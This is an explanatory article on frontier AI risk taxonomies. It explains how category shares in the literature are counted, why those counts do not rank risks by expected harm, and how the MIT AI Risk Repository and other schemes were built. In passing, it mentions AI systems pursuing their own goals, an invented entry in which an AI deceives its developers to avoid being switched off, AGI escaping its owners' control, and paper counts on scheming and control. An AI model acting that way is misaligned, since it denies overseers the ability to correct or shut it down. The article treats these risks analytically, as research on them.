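# Frontier AI risk taxonomies: what category shares in the literature measure, and how to rank risks by importance

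## What is a risk taxonomy, and what does a category's share measure?

A risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting risks. Typical categories for artificial intelligence (AI) are privacy, fraud, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers, companies and governments build taxonomies partly to agree on what terms mean. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Two people could therefore agree that privacy is the top AI risk but mean different risks.

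To calculate a category's share, a researcher gathers a set of documents (the corpus) and codes it, which means using written rules to assign each document, or each risk that a document mentions, to a category. She then divides the number of items in the category by the total number she counted. The shares rank categories by how many documents or how many mentioned risks they contain, depending on which she counted. They are not a ranking of dangers, though they look like one, because she can code a document without knowing how probable a risk is or how much damage it would do. Slattery and colleagues name this as a limit of their own database, which does not capture likelihood or severity.

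Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include leading models for specialised fields and the agents and robots built on them, and sets no threshold for a model's size or training compute. Under either definition, the systems that count as frontier AI change as models improve, so documents written a few years apart can use the term for systems with quite different abilities.

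### Hazard, harm and expected harm

Ice on a front step is a hazard, and a visitor's broken wrist from slipping on it would be a harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the British product-safety regulator, also counts economic loss as harm. Taxonomies of AI risk need something like this broader definition, since much of what they list, such as lost jobs, false beliefs, and unfair decisions, involves no physical injury.

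Severity is how much harm results if the risk materialises, so a broken hip is more severe than a bruise. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period and scenario, such as "one in ten this winter if nobody salts the step". According to ISO/IEC, this probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event such as a slip occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same hazard can therefore carry a large or a tiny risk. Exposure to an icy front step is zero if nobody uses the door, and a handrail lowers the probability of a fracture even though the ice remains.

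Expected harm puts severity and likelihood together: multiply each possible amount of harm by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose that over one winter there is a 10% chance that a visitor bruises a knee and loses two days of normal activity, and a 1% chance that a visitor breaks a hip and loses ninety. The expected harm is

0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × 90 = 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 days.

A bruised knee is ten times as likely as a hip injury, but the hip injury accounts for more than four fifths of the total expected harm. If the owner kept a diary of accidents on the step, most of the entries would be about bruised knees.

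The sum is easy to calculate because the example supplies the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), engineers can infer a component's failure rate from long experience with it, but expert estimates for a new type of component are far less certain. Frontier AI is more like the new component. Some philosophers also object that this kind of technical definition leaves out things a risk assessment should include.

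The word "risk" is also ambiguous. The encyclopedia entry lists five technical meanings, and four of them apply to the doorstep example: the unwanted event (the fall), its cause (the ice), its probability (one in ten), and its statistical expectation (1.1 days). The fifth concerns decisions under known probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes another meaning, used in business standards: the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones.

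Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so a risk in their sense has a size. Slattery and colleagues, who collect risks from other people's taxonomies, define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. That definition is sensible for collecting risks, but the collected entries are descriptions, and counting them doesn't measure the amount of risk in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

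### Taxonomies, registers and threat models

Unlike a taxonomy, some other ways of recording risks have a place for how large each risk is. Suppose a bank worries about criminals who use AI to imitate a customer's voice. A taxonomy would list this as one example under a heading such as fraud, which helps the bank notice the problem and find similar ones. Bengio and colleagues place taxonomies under risk identification, a separate task from estimating a risk's size.

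Bengio and colleagues describe a risk register as a repository of risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. The bank's register might list voice imitation as a risk of medium severity and high likelihood, owned by the head of telephone banking and mitigated by calling the customer back on a known number before any large transfer. Severity and likelihood need separate columns, as the icy step example showed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rates them separately for a single hazard, a language model whose output encodes bias for or against certain groups. Registers also change as circumstances change. If the call-back rule works, the bank can lower the likelihood rating or delete the row, while "fraud" stays in the taxonomy.

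A threat model is a causal story of how the harm comes about. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a threat actor exploits a hazard to cause a harmful event, and a target suffers the harm. In the bank example, a criminal collects recordings of a customer from social media, clones the voice, telephones the bank, gets past the security questions and moves the money. Each step can fail, so an analyst can give each one a probability. The last step also has a cost, and the methodology paper measures harm from cyberattacks in US dollars. If the harm would be an accident, the story starts with a malfunction or a mistake instead of a criminal.

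### Three quantities that all go by the name of "share"

A taxonomy usually doesn't record how large each risk is, so people who want numbers from one tend to get them by counting. They count at least three different things.

The first is the share of extracted entries. The researcher copies every separate risk out of every document and assigns each one to a category. A category's share is its entries divided by all entries. If an author lists ten kinds of privacy violation, privacy gains ten entries.

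The second is document coverage, the fraction of documents that mention a category at least once. A document that lists ten kinds of privacy violation counts the same as one that mentions privacy in a single line. Slattery and colleagues report both entry shares and document coverage for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from published taxonomies.

The third is the share of papers in a corpus, usually one of ordinary research papers, most of which propose no taxonomy. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of conference papers and assign each paper exactly one main class, such as AI safety or AI ethics. They call the class definitions their main design decision, because the model does not learn from the papers what counts as safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts for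 keywords and divided the number of papers in each area by the total number published at the same venues.

An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. Three documents list a total of twenty risks in three categories. For the third measure, each document's main subject is the category in which it lists the most risks.

| Category | Entries in document A | Entries in document B | Entries in document C | Share of entries | Document coverage | Share of papers by main subject |
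|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Fraud | 0 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 67% | 67% |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Privacy ranks first by number of entries but last by document coverage, because one document splits it into many entries and the other two omit it. Cyberattacks rank first by document coverage but last by number of entries, because all three documents mention them only briefly. Fraud ranks first by main subject, a measure on which cyberattacks have no share at all. The same twenty lines of text can therefore produce three different top categories, each correct for its measure.

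In the example, the entry shares add up to 100%, and so do the shares by main subject. The coverage figures add up to 200% because one document can mention several categories, so they can't be shown as slices of a pie chart.

A category's share also depends on what the denominator includes. Adding seven papers about faster computer chips to the corpus lowers fraud's share of papers from 67% to 20%, even though the number of papers about fraud stays the same. Chalkidis and Søgaard's percentages have a similarly inclusive denominator. The denominator also matters when counting incidents instead of documents. In the World Internet Conference's chart of harms from reported AI incidents, one incident can carry several labels, such as physical injury and economic loss, and the denominator is the total number of labels. An incident with three labels therefore counts three times as much as an incident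 with one, and a category with a fifth of the labels does not necessarily appear in a fifth of the incidents.

Entry share depends on how many authors raise a subject and how finely they divide it. Document coverage is the proportion of authors who thought of the subject at all. Of the three measures, the share of papers comes closest to measuring research attention, the amount of work that a risk receives. It is still a rough guide, because a paper may represent a weekend's work or three years' work, and unpublished work isn't counted.

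### From share to importance

The tempting step is to go from any of these numbers to a priority. It comes in two forms:

- Category X has the largest share, so X matters most.
- Category X has the smallest share, so X is neglected.

A category's share of the literature will roughly follow its importance if researchers mostly study what worries them and worry about the right things. The counts cannot confirm that they do. A small share indicates that a risk receives little work, but a risk is neglected only if it receives little work relative to what would be useful. Inferring neglect from a small share therefore assumes that every category could make good use of about the same amount of work.

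The second form is easy to find in published work, usually with some supporting argument. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that deskilling (losing an ability by leaving the work to AI) and addiction to AI systems received the least attention of the areas they compared, and they call these risks overlooked. They also review studies that link over-reliance on AI to cognitive decline and addiction, and their argument depends on that review. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the welfare of AI systems, which few of their documents mention, deserves attention. They too add a premise, that nobody can yet confidently rule out that increasingly advanced systems will be sentient. Ziosi and colleagues, who catalogue unsolved problems in managing frontier AI risk, warn readers not to take a short list of problems in some area as a sign of lower importance. This is a fair warning against the first form,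 but they then take the short lists as a sign that those areas are underexplored, which is close to the second form.

One hypothetical case is enough to refute both. A country's hospitals adopt an AI assistant, and over the next year researchers publish 100 papers on what might go wrong with it.

- Sixty papers deal with rude replies to patients. There is a 90% chance that these do $1 million of harm, so the expected harm is $900,000.
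- Thirty-five deal with wrong drug doses. There is a 5% chance of a failure that does $400 million of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. The hospitals still have no reliable check on the doses.
- Five deal with appointments that go astray when the clocks change. There is a 50% chance of $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $50,000. The fifth paper contains a complete and free repair, and every hospital has agreed to install it.

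Rudeness has the largest share, but wrong doses cause more than twenty times as much expected harm. The clock error has the smallest share but isn't neglected, because the five existing papers left no work to do. If any of the three is neglected, it is the dosing problem, which has seven times as many papers as the clock error but is still unsolved. The figures don't show how tractable it is, meaning how much the risk would fall for a given amount of additional work. Thirty-five more papers might or might not produce a working check.

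## How is a taxonomy built from the literature?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a taxonomy built from other taxonomies. Slattery and colleagues searched for published AI risk taxonomies, copied the risks from each one, and sorted them into a single set of categories. They used software and fixed rules for some of this work, but people decided which documents to include and what the categories would be.

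### Finding the documents

A record counted as a search result if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of these groups:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review", or any word that begins with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

These words are so common that a review of how well AI predicts the risk of a heart attack could meet all three conditions without discussing the risks of AI. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. The search returned 13,171 records. Citations and experts' suggestions added about 4,200 more, for a total of 17,288 unique records.

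Two of the authors screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from a screener's decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the pile. They first labelled 264 randomly chosen records to give the program something to learn from. After that, each screener judged the record at the top, the program revised its ranking, and so on. Relevant records tend to come early in such a ranking, so at some point it makes sense to stop. The screeners planned to stop once they had met four conditions:

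- They had screened more than 10% of the records.
- They had screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant.
- The last 50 records had all been irrelevant.
- They had come across all four key papers that they already knew to be relevant.

They met the first three conditions but not the fourth, because one key paper was still several thousand places down the list. They switched from a model that compares the words in texts to one that compares their meaning, and the paper appeared within the first two records. They screened 7,945 records in total and left 9,343 unscreened. If both models had ranked a relevant paper low, and they didn't already know about it, they would have missed it without noticing.

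Screening left 91 documents to read in full, and 43 of them qualified. The search string had found 21 of the 43, citations had led to 13, and experts had suggested nine. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. The search string therefore accounts for 21 of the 74 documents and recommendations for 40. Slattery and colleagues ask for recommendations partly from researchers whose frameworks they have already included, so the collection depends a good deal on whose work the recommenders know.

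The criteria for including a document matter at least as much as the search. Slattery and colleagues required each document to propose its own classification of AI risks, not just discuss someone else's, and to cover more than one sector or location. They excluded documents in languages other than English, documents about how to carry out a risk assessment, and documents about a single category of risk. Even a thorough paper would be excluded if it dealt only with types of unfair decision-making.

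Because of this last rule, the repository can be used to measure, for example, how often people who set out to list AI risks in general include unfair decisions, but not how much research exists on unfair decisions, since most of that research was never eligible. Slattery and colleagues added the rule after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule did not exclude every narrow document. In their tables, one of the 74 documents has risks only under environmental harm, and another only under interactions between AI systems.

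### Copying out the risks

Five of the authors then went through the documents and copied each risk into a spreadsheet, with its name, description and page number. They kept the original wording where they could, to avoid imposing their own reading. An entry can be a whole category, such as "Privacy risks", or a subcategory, such as leaking sensitive information.

The result was 1,725 entries, of which Slattery and colleagues could place 1,506 (87%) in their main taxonomy. The others lacked the necessary detail or weren't really risks. One source, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. Two of the 74 documents supplied no entries, and one of these was a report on a model for credit risk.

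The number of entries per document varies widely. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository's first version in August 2024 had about 770 entries from 43 documents. Nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 more entries, and another nine added that December contributed about 200.

### Fitting the categories to the risks

There are two obvious ways to sort a pile of 770 risks. One is to take an existing taxonomy and put each risk into it, which is quick but leaves no place for anything its author didn't think of. The other is to read everything and let groups emerge, which is slow and may not produce a coherent scheme. Slattery and colleagues combined the two with best-fit framework synthesis, a method that they took from health research. It works like this:

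1. Choose the existing taxonomy that suits the material best.
2. Code a batch of risks by that taxonomy's definitions.
3. Collect the risks that fit nowhere and look for themes among them.
4. Add, rename or split categories to make room for those themes.
5. Repeat with another batch until all the relevant risks have a place.

They started from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues of risks from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It was among the most cited schemes in their collection, it was broad, and Weidinger's group had already revised it over several publications. It has 20 subcategories in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards (mostly leaks of private data), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

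The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, here with shortened names:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
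| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

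The first six domains are recognisably Weidinger's six areas. The seventh is new, and the history of its "dangerous capabilities" subdomain illustrates how the method works.

Weidinger and colleagues had no category for an AI system that pursues its own aims. They listed deception and manipulation, but as things that a human-like chatbot might make easier. In the first round, one of the repository's authors coded 100 risks. The risks that most often didn't fit the existing categories concerned safety failures, technical limitations and security weaknesses, so the team added a seventh category. One of its subcategories was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which researchers usually call misalignment. Dangerous capabilities didn't yet have their own heading.

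The second round covered another 100 risks and did not change the misalignment category. A separate heading for lethal autonomous weapons, added in the first round, disappeared in the second, and the repository now describes such weapons mainly under its heading for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In the third round, the same author coded the remaining 577 risks and showed the result to all the co-authors. They concluded that the misalignment category mixed what an AI system does with what it is able to do, so they split it and made "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" a subdomain.

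Three invented entries show where the lines now run:

- "AI systems may become able to persuade people of almost anything" describes an ability and belongs under dangerous capabilities.
- "An AI system may deceive its developers so that they do not switch it off" describes behaviour and belongs under misalignment.
- "Terrorists may use AI to design a biological weapon" describes what people do with an ability, and belongs under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

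All three involve a dangerous capability. Even after the split, the definition of misalignment still mentions AI systems that use deception or manipulation to achieve their goals. An entry's category therefore depends heavily on which part of the scenario its original author described.

The three rounds ended with 23 subdomains, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) gave the same number that December. The team has since added only one subdomain, multi-agent risks (risks from AI systems that interact with one another), although the number of entries has more than doubled since the three rounds. The description of this subdomain rests largely on a single 2025 paper by Hammond and colleagues, and all the risks from that paper are classified under it.

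That could mean that the categories were good, or that coders get used to existing categories and fit new material into them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that a ready-made framework is faster to use but reflects a particular perspective, which may not match how the original authors thought about their risks.

### Causes on a separate list

Some published schemes sorted risks by what harm results, while others sorted them by how the harm comes about. Slattery and colleagues couldn't merge the two kinds, so they built a second taxonomy for causes. They started from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, which lists eight ways an AI system might become dangerous.

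After three rounds of revision, the causal taxonomy classifies each entry by whether the source presents a human or an AI system as the cause, whether the outcome is intentional or unintentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each criterion also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. For example, when a person uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the cause is human, the outcome is intentional, and the risk arises after deployment. The domain taxonomy places the same entry under disinformation.

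### One risk, one category

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, involves both misinformation and malicious actors. Their coding rule still puts each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. The definitions help here because the misinformation domain covers falsehoods that an AI system produces by accident, while deliberate falsehoods go under malicious actors. But if an author writes only that "AI may flood the internet with false stories", the coder has to decide which kind the author meant.

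Three authors did the coding, with one person coding each entry and discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside the team would put the same risks in the same categories, and they list this as future work. Until that is tested, small differences between neighbouring subdomains deserve little weight.

Four outside experts and potential users reviewed a draft of the causal taxonomy, and one suggested recording severity and likelihood because both matter a great deal to policy. The team left this for future work. In the published paper, they say that how attention should be divided between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review doesn't cover.

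They are less cautious about the repository's uses, saying that it can guide research priorities and help organisations decide where to put resources. Neil Thompson, one of the authors, described a narrower use in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. He called the repository a checklist, which could reveal that everyone was concentrating on one risk and overlooking others of similar importance. That is a reasonable use for a checklist, but users would have to judge separately whether the risks are similarly important.

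### Systemic risks in alphabetical order

Uuk and colleagues (2024) built *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* from academic work on systemic risks from AI, whether or not that work contained a taxonomy. They use "systemic risks" to mean large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, a definition they took from the European Union's AI Act.

Their search therefore used words about scale. They compared two versions on samples of up to 200 recent titles from each of three databases. The first matched a word such as "catastrophic" combined with a word such as "harm", and about 13% of its results were relevant. The second matched only fixed phrases such as "existential risk" or "societal impact". They chose the second because about 25% of its results were relevant. It found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened all of these without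 software to rank them. They then checked 112 of the documents more closely and kept 86.

Uuk and colleagues did a rapid review of the 86 documents and, using the AI Act's definitions and examples as a guide, drew up 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They made a separate list of 50 sources of risk, things that cause or contribute to the harm.

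Uuk and colleagues classify dangerous capabilities as sources of risk. Their list of sources includes the ability to persuade people, the ability to modify pathogens, and capabilities that people could turn into weapons. Slattery and colleagues put capabilities like these in a separate risk subdomain, so anyone who compared only the two lists of risks would wrongly conclude that Uuk and colleagues had forgotten them.

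Uuk and colleagues list their categories alphabetically rather than by severity or likelihood because, they say, the relative importance of the risks may vary with context and over time. They call the taxonomy purely descriptive and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. The list also doesn't give the number of papers for each category, so it doesn't rank the risks by how much attention they get. Uuk and colleagues do say that policymakers can use the taxonomy as groundwork for setting priorities.

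### Six categories from sixteen articles

A review can also be very small. McLean, Read and colleagues (2023), in *The risks associated with artificial general intelligence*, looked only at peer-reviewed work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Sixteen articles qualified. From these they identified six categories of risk:

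- AGI that removes itself from the control of its owners or managers
- AGI that receives or develops unsafe goals
- the development of unsafe AGI
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI
- existential risks

The six categories are separate risks, but they can also be stages of a single scenario. Suppose a badly managed company builds an unsafe system, and the system develops a harmful goal, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. That scenario involves at least five of the six categories, so a coder's choice of just one would be almost arbitrary.

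Slattery and colleagues included this review among their 74 documents and placed its risks in only four of their subdomains: competitive dynamics, governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. They have no subdomain for existential risk, which they treat as an outcome that several subdomains could lead to. If they had started their synthesis from McLean and colleagues' categories instead of Weidinger's, they might well have divided loss of control more finely and discrimination or misinformation more coarsely.

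McLean and colleagues say in their abstract that AGI poses great risk, but this is a judgement about AGI as a whole and doesn't rank the six categories. Their evidence would have made such a ranking difficult. The MIT AI Risk Repository team's summary, *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), notes that philosophical discussion was by far the most common method in the articles and that there was little risk modelling.

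### Grouping by impact

The World Internet Conference didn't derive its categories by counting or coding papers. Its writing group looked at existing frameworks and then chose to group the risks of frontier AI by what they affect. To assess the groups, it drew on safety tests of AI models, records of incidents, and the judgements of experts and institutions. It left out military uses altogether. There are five areas:

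- Misuse and criminal risks cover fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge.
- Information integrity risks cover false or synthetic content that damages public debate and trust.
- Critical system risks arise when AI fails, or people rely on it too much, in infrastructure, public services and important decisions.
- Social cognition and structural risks build up slowly in employment, education and people's capacity for independent judgement.
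- Catastrophic and existential risks involve severe harm that is hard to reverse, such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

The writing group accepts that a single incident often belongs in several areas, and it has no rule for assigning it to only one. It also defines its areas by different criteria. The first is defined mainly by who causes the harm and the fifth by how bad the harm is, so a criminal's use of AI to start a pandemic would belong in both.

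Unlike Uuk and colleagues, the World Internet Conference says which areas matter most at present. It calls the first three the most pressing because they have already caused considerable harm. It says that the fourth has done limited harm so far, and that the fifth could have severe consequences under conditions that nobody understands well. A summary chart gives each area a line on evidence and a line on severity. The severity lines are hard to compare because the one for misuse describes actual harm and rising incident numbers, while the one for catastrophic risks partly describes potential consequences.

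For deciding how to respond, the writing group uses two scales, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency goes up when harm is already occurring, when it spreads fast, and when there is little time to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it. The combinations lead to four kinds of response:

| | Local or easily corrected consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
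|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Safety tests before deployment, and ways to intervene afterwards |
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

These are qualitative judgements with no numerical thresholds, and different situations within one area can fall in different boxes. Neither scale measures probability, so a disaster with a one in ten chance and one with a one in a million chance could end up in the same box if they were equally urgent and equally bad. The chart can help a regulator choose a type of response, but it doesn't estimate expected harm.

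### The same risk in four taxonomies

Suppose that a paper warns that AI could help somebody make a virus more lethal. Each of the four taxonomies handles this differently:

| Taxonomy | Where the warning would go |
|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, or dangerous capabilities if the paper describes only what the AI system can do |
| Uuk and colleagues | Warfare, with the ability to modify pathogens as a source of the risk |
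| McLean and colleagues | Nowhere, unless the AI system is an AGI |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and criminal risks, catastrophic and existential risks, or both |

The percentages for "misuse" in two of these schemes therefore can't be compared until someone has matched up the individual risks they cover.

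## Which risks get the most and the least attention?

Taxonomies, research papers and laws almost never cover the welfare of AI systems, but they differ on most other risks. For example, weapons rank near the top in taxonomies, while the major machine-learning conferences accept almost no papers on biological risk.

### Taxonomies

In the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues found risks in the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 78% of the documents, and socioeconomic or environmental harms in 77%. Malicious use appeared in 73%, discrimination and toxicity in 70%, privacy and security in 67%, human-computer interaction in 52%, and misinformation in 47%. These percentages exclude the two documents that supplied no entries.

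A broad domain can reach a high figure easily. The top two have six subdomains each, and a document counts if it mentions any one of them. The subdomains separate the risks better:

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
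| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 51% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 4% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 34% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% |
| Toxic content | 33% | 8% |
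| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 3% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

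Only the first five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents. The median document covers a third of the subdomains (eight of 24), the broadest covers 20, and the narrowest covers one. Two documents (3%) cover AI welfare, one of them from 2016, and five (7%) cover multi-agent risks.

Some risks rank very differently in the two columns. Toxic content ties for first place by entries, although only a third of the documents mention it. False or misleading information has about the same share of entries as multi-agent risks, but five times as many documents mention it.

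Most of these documents don't discuss frontier AI by name. In 27 of the 74, the authors never define what type of AI they mean. Another 13 are about large language models, ten about generative AI, eight about general-purpose AI and four about artificial general intelligence. The figures therefore describe what people list as risks of AI in general. They are fairly up to date, since all but five of the documents appeared after 2020.

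Slattery and colleagues also classified the entries by the cause, intent and timing of the risk. Humans are given as the cause in 81% of the entries on fraud and targeted manipulation, and AI systems in 87% of those on false or misleading information. Of the entries on concentration of power, 35% present it as intentional, 33% present it as unintentional, and 31% leave the intent unclear. Most entries describe risks that arise after deployment. Governance failure is the only subdomain whose entries mainly describe risks that arise before deployment.

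### Conference papers

A research paper about a risk usually takes months to write, far longer than a one-line mention in a taxonomy. Silva and Oduro counted papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning and AI in general, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. These conferences accepted 69,290 papers with usable abstracts. A language model first picked out 8,374 that seemed to be mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. A model from the same family, given longer instructions, then dropped the papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue and assigned the rest to subdomains. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, together about 9% of the 69,290.

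Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025.

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. The table shows them with some of the smallest:

| Safety topic | What the papers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
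| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks that expose a model's failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as people intend | 398 |
| Multi-agent safety | Interactions between AI systems | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | AI systems that hide what they are doing | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests of whether a model could help to cause serious harm | 11 |
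| Control | Ways to limit a model that may be untrustworthy | 2 |
| Biological risk | Help with biological weapons and similar threats | 1 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 1 |

Scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biological risk add up to 28 papers, which suggests that papers mainly about these subjects are rare at the big conferences. Silva and Oduro go too far when they conclude that the catastrophic risks with which the field makes its public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. The large topics in the table are methods that people use against several risks. A researcher who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is working on a catastrophic risk, but her paper may well count under alignment training, because each paper has only one primary topic. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints, workshops,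 company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one might expect to find tests of dangerous capabilities.

A similar count that runs into 2026 supports this finding. Three of the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 up to ICML 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. Interpretability was again the largest topic, with 657 papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations had 55, biological risk had three and AI welfare had two. All three conferences are among Silva and Oduro's ten, so the two counts include many of the same papers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The higher number here for dangerous-capability evaluations may partly reflect recent growth, since 999 of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2026.

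Some safety topics lost share only because others grew faster. In Silva and Oduro's corpus, the share of safety papers in the group of topics that includes interpretability fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the number of papers rose from 19 to about 417. The share on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, fell from 18% to 0.6%. Those percentages correspond to six papers in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025, although Silva and Oduro write that the topic almost disappeared.

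Of the ethics papers, 42% are about fairness and discrimination, and 23% are about privacy and surveillance. The second group has 949 papers on privacy and 27 on surveillance and policing. Another 58 papers cover labour and data work, and 33 cover environmental and societal impact. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted to AI ethics and society, have much more on governance, accountability and public participation.

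Silva and Oduro, who were mainly interested in racial harm, found 254 papers in which race was a central or substantial topic. Of these, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of the whole corpus, and 30 appeared at the four machine-learning conferences, which published 76.5%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in the abstract and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers, however each was classified, and found only three that describe the racial harm in terms of safety.

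A second language model coded a sample of the same papers and chose the same group of topics as the first 85% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish 761 papers from 19, but too low to make a difference between two papers and one meaningful.

### Cognitive and mental health

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics for work on how AI assistants affect their users. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, of which more than 2,000 concerned AI safety in a broad sense. Ten concerned harm to cognition or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about deskilling.

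Chalkidis and Søgaard compared how many papers covered five areas of AI risk. Information hazards and discrimination or hate speech had the most, followed by malicious use, then violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate content, and last cognitive and mental health. By "information hazards" they mean factual errors and misinformation, not leaks of private data. They left out socioeconomic and environmental harm, so the ranking doesn't show that cognitive and mental health is the least studied of all AI risks.

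They found a similar pattern at the FAccT conference, where information hazards again had the most papers, and in technical reports and other documentation for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. In those documents, developers discussed discrimination from early on and said little about the effects of relying on AI.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines the category. A third of the documents in the MIT repository mention overreliance and unsafe use, so people who write taxonomies are well aware of the problem. The amount of research is also larger if one includes work on misplaced trust, such as studies of people who follow an AI system's advice when they shouldn't.

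### Safety papers and ethics papers side by side

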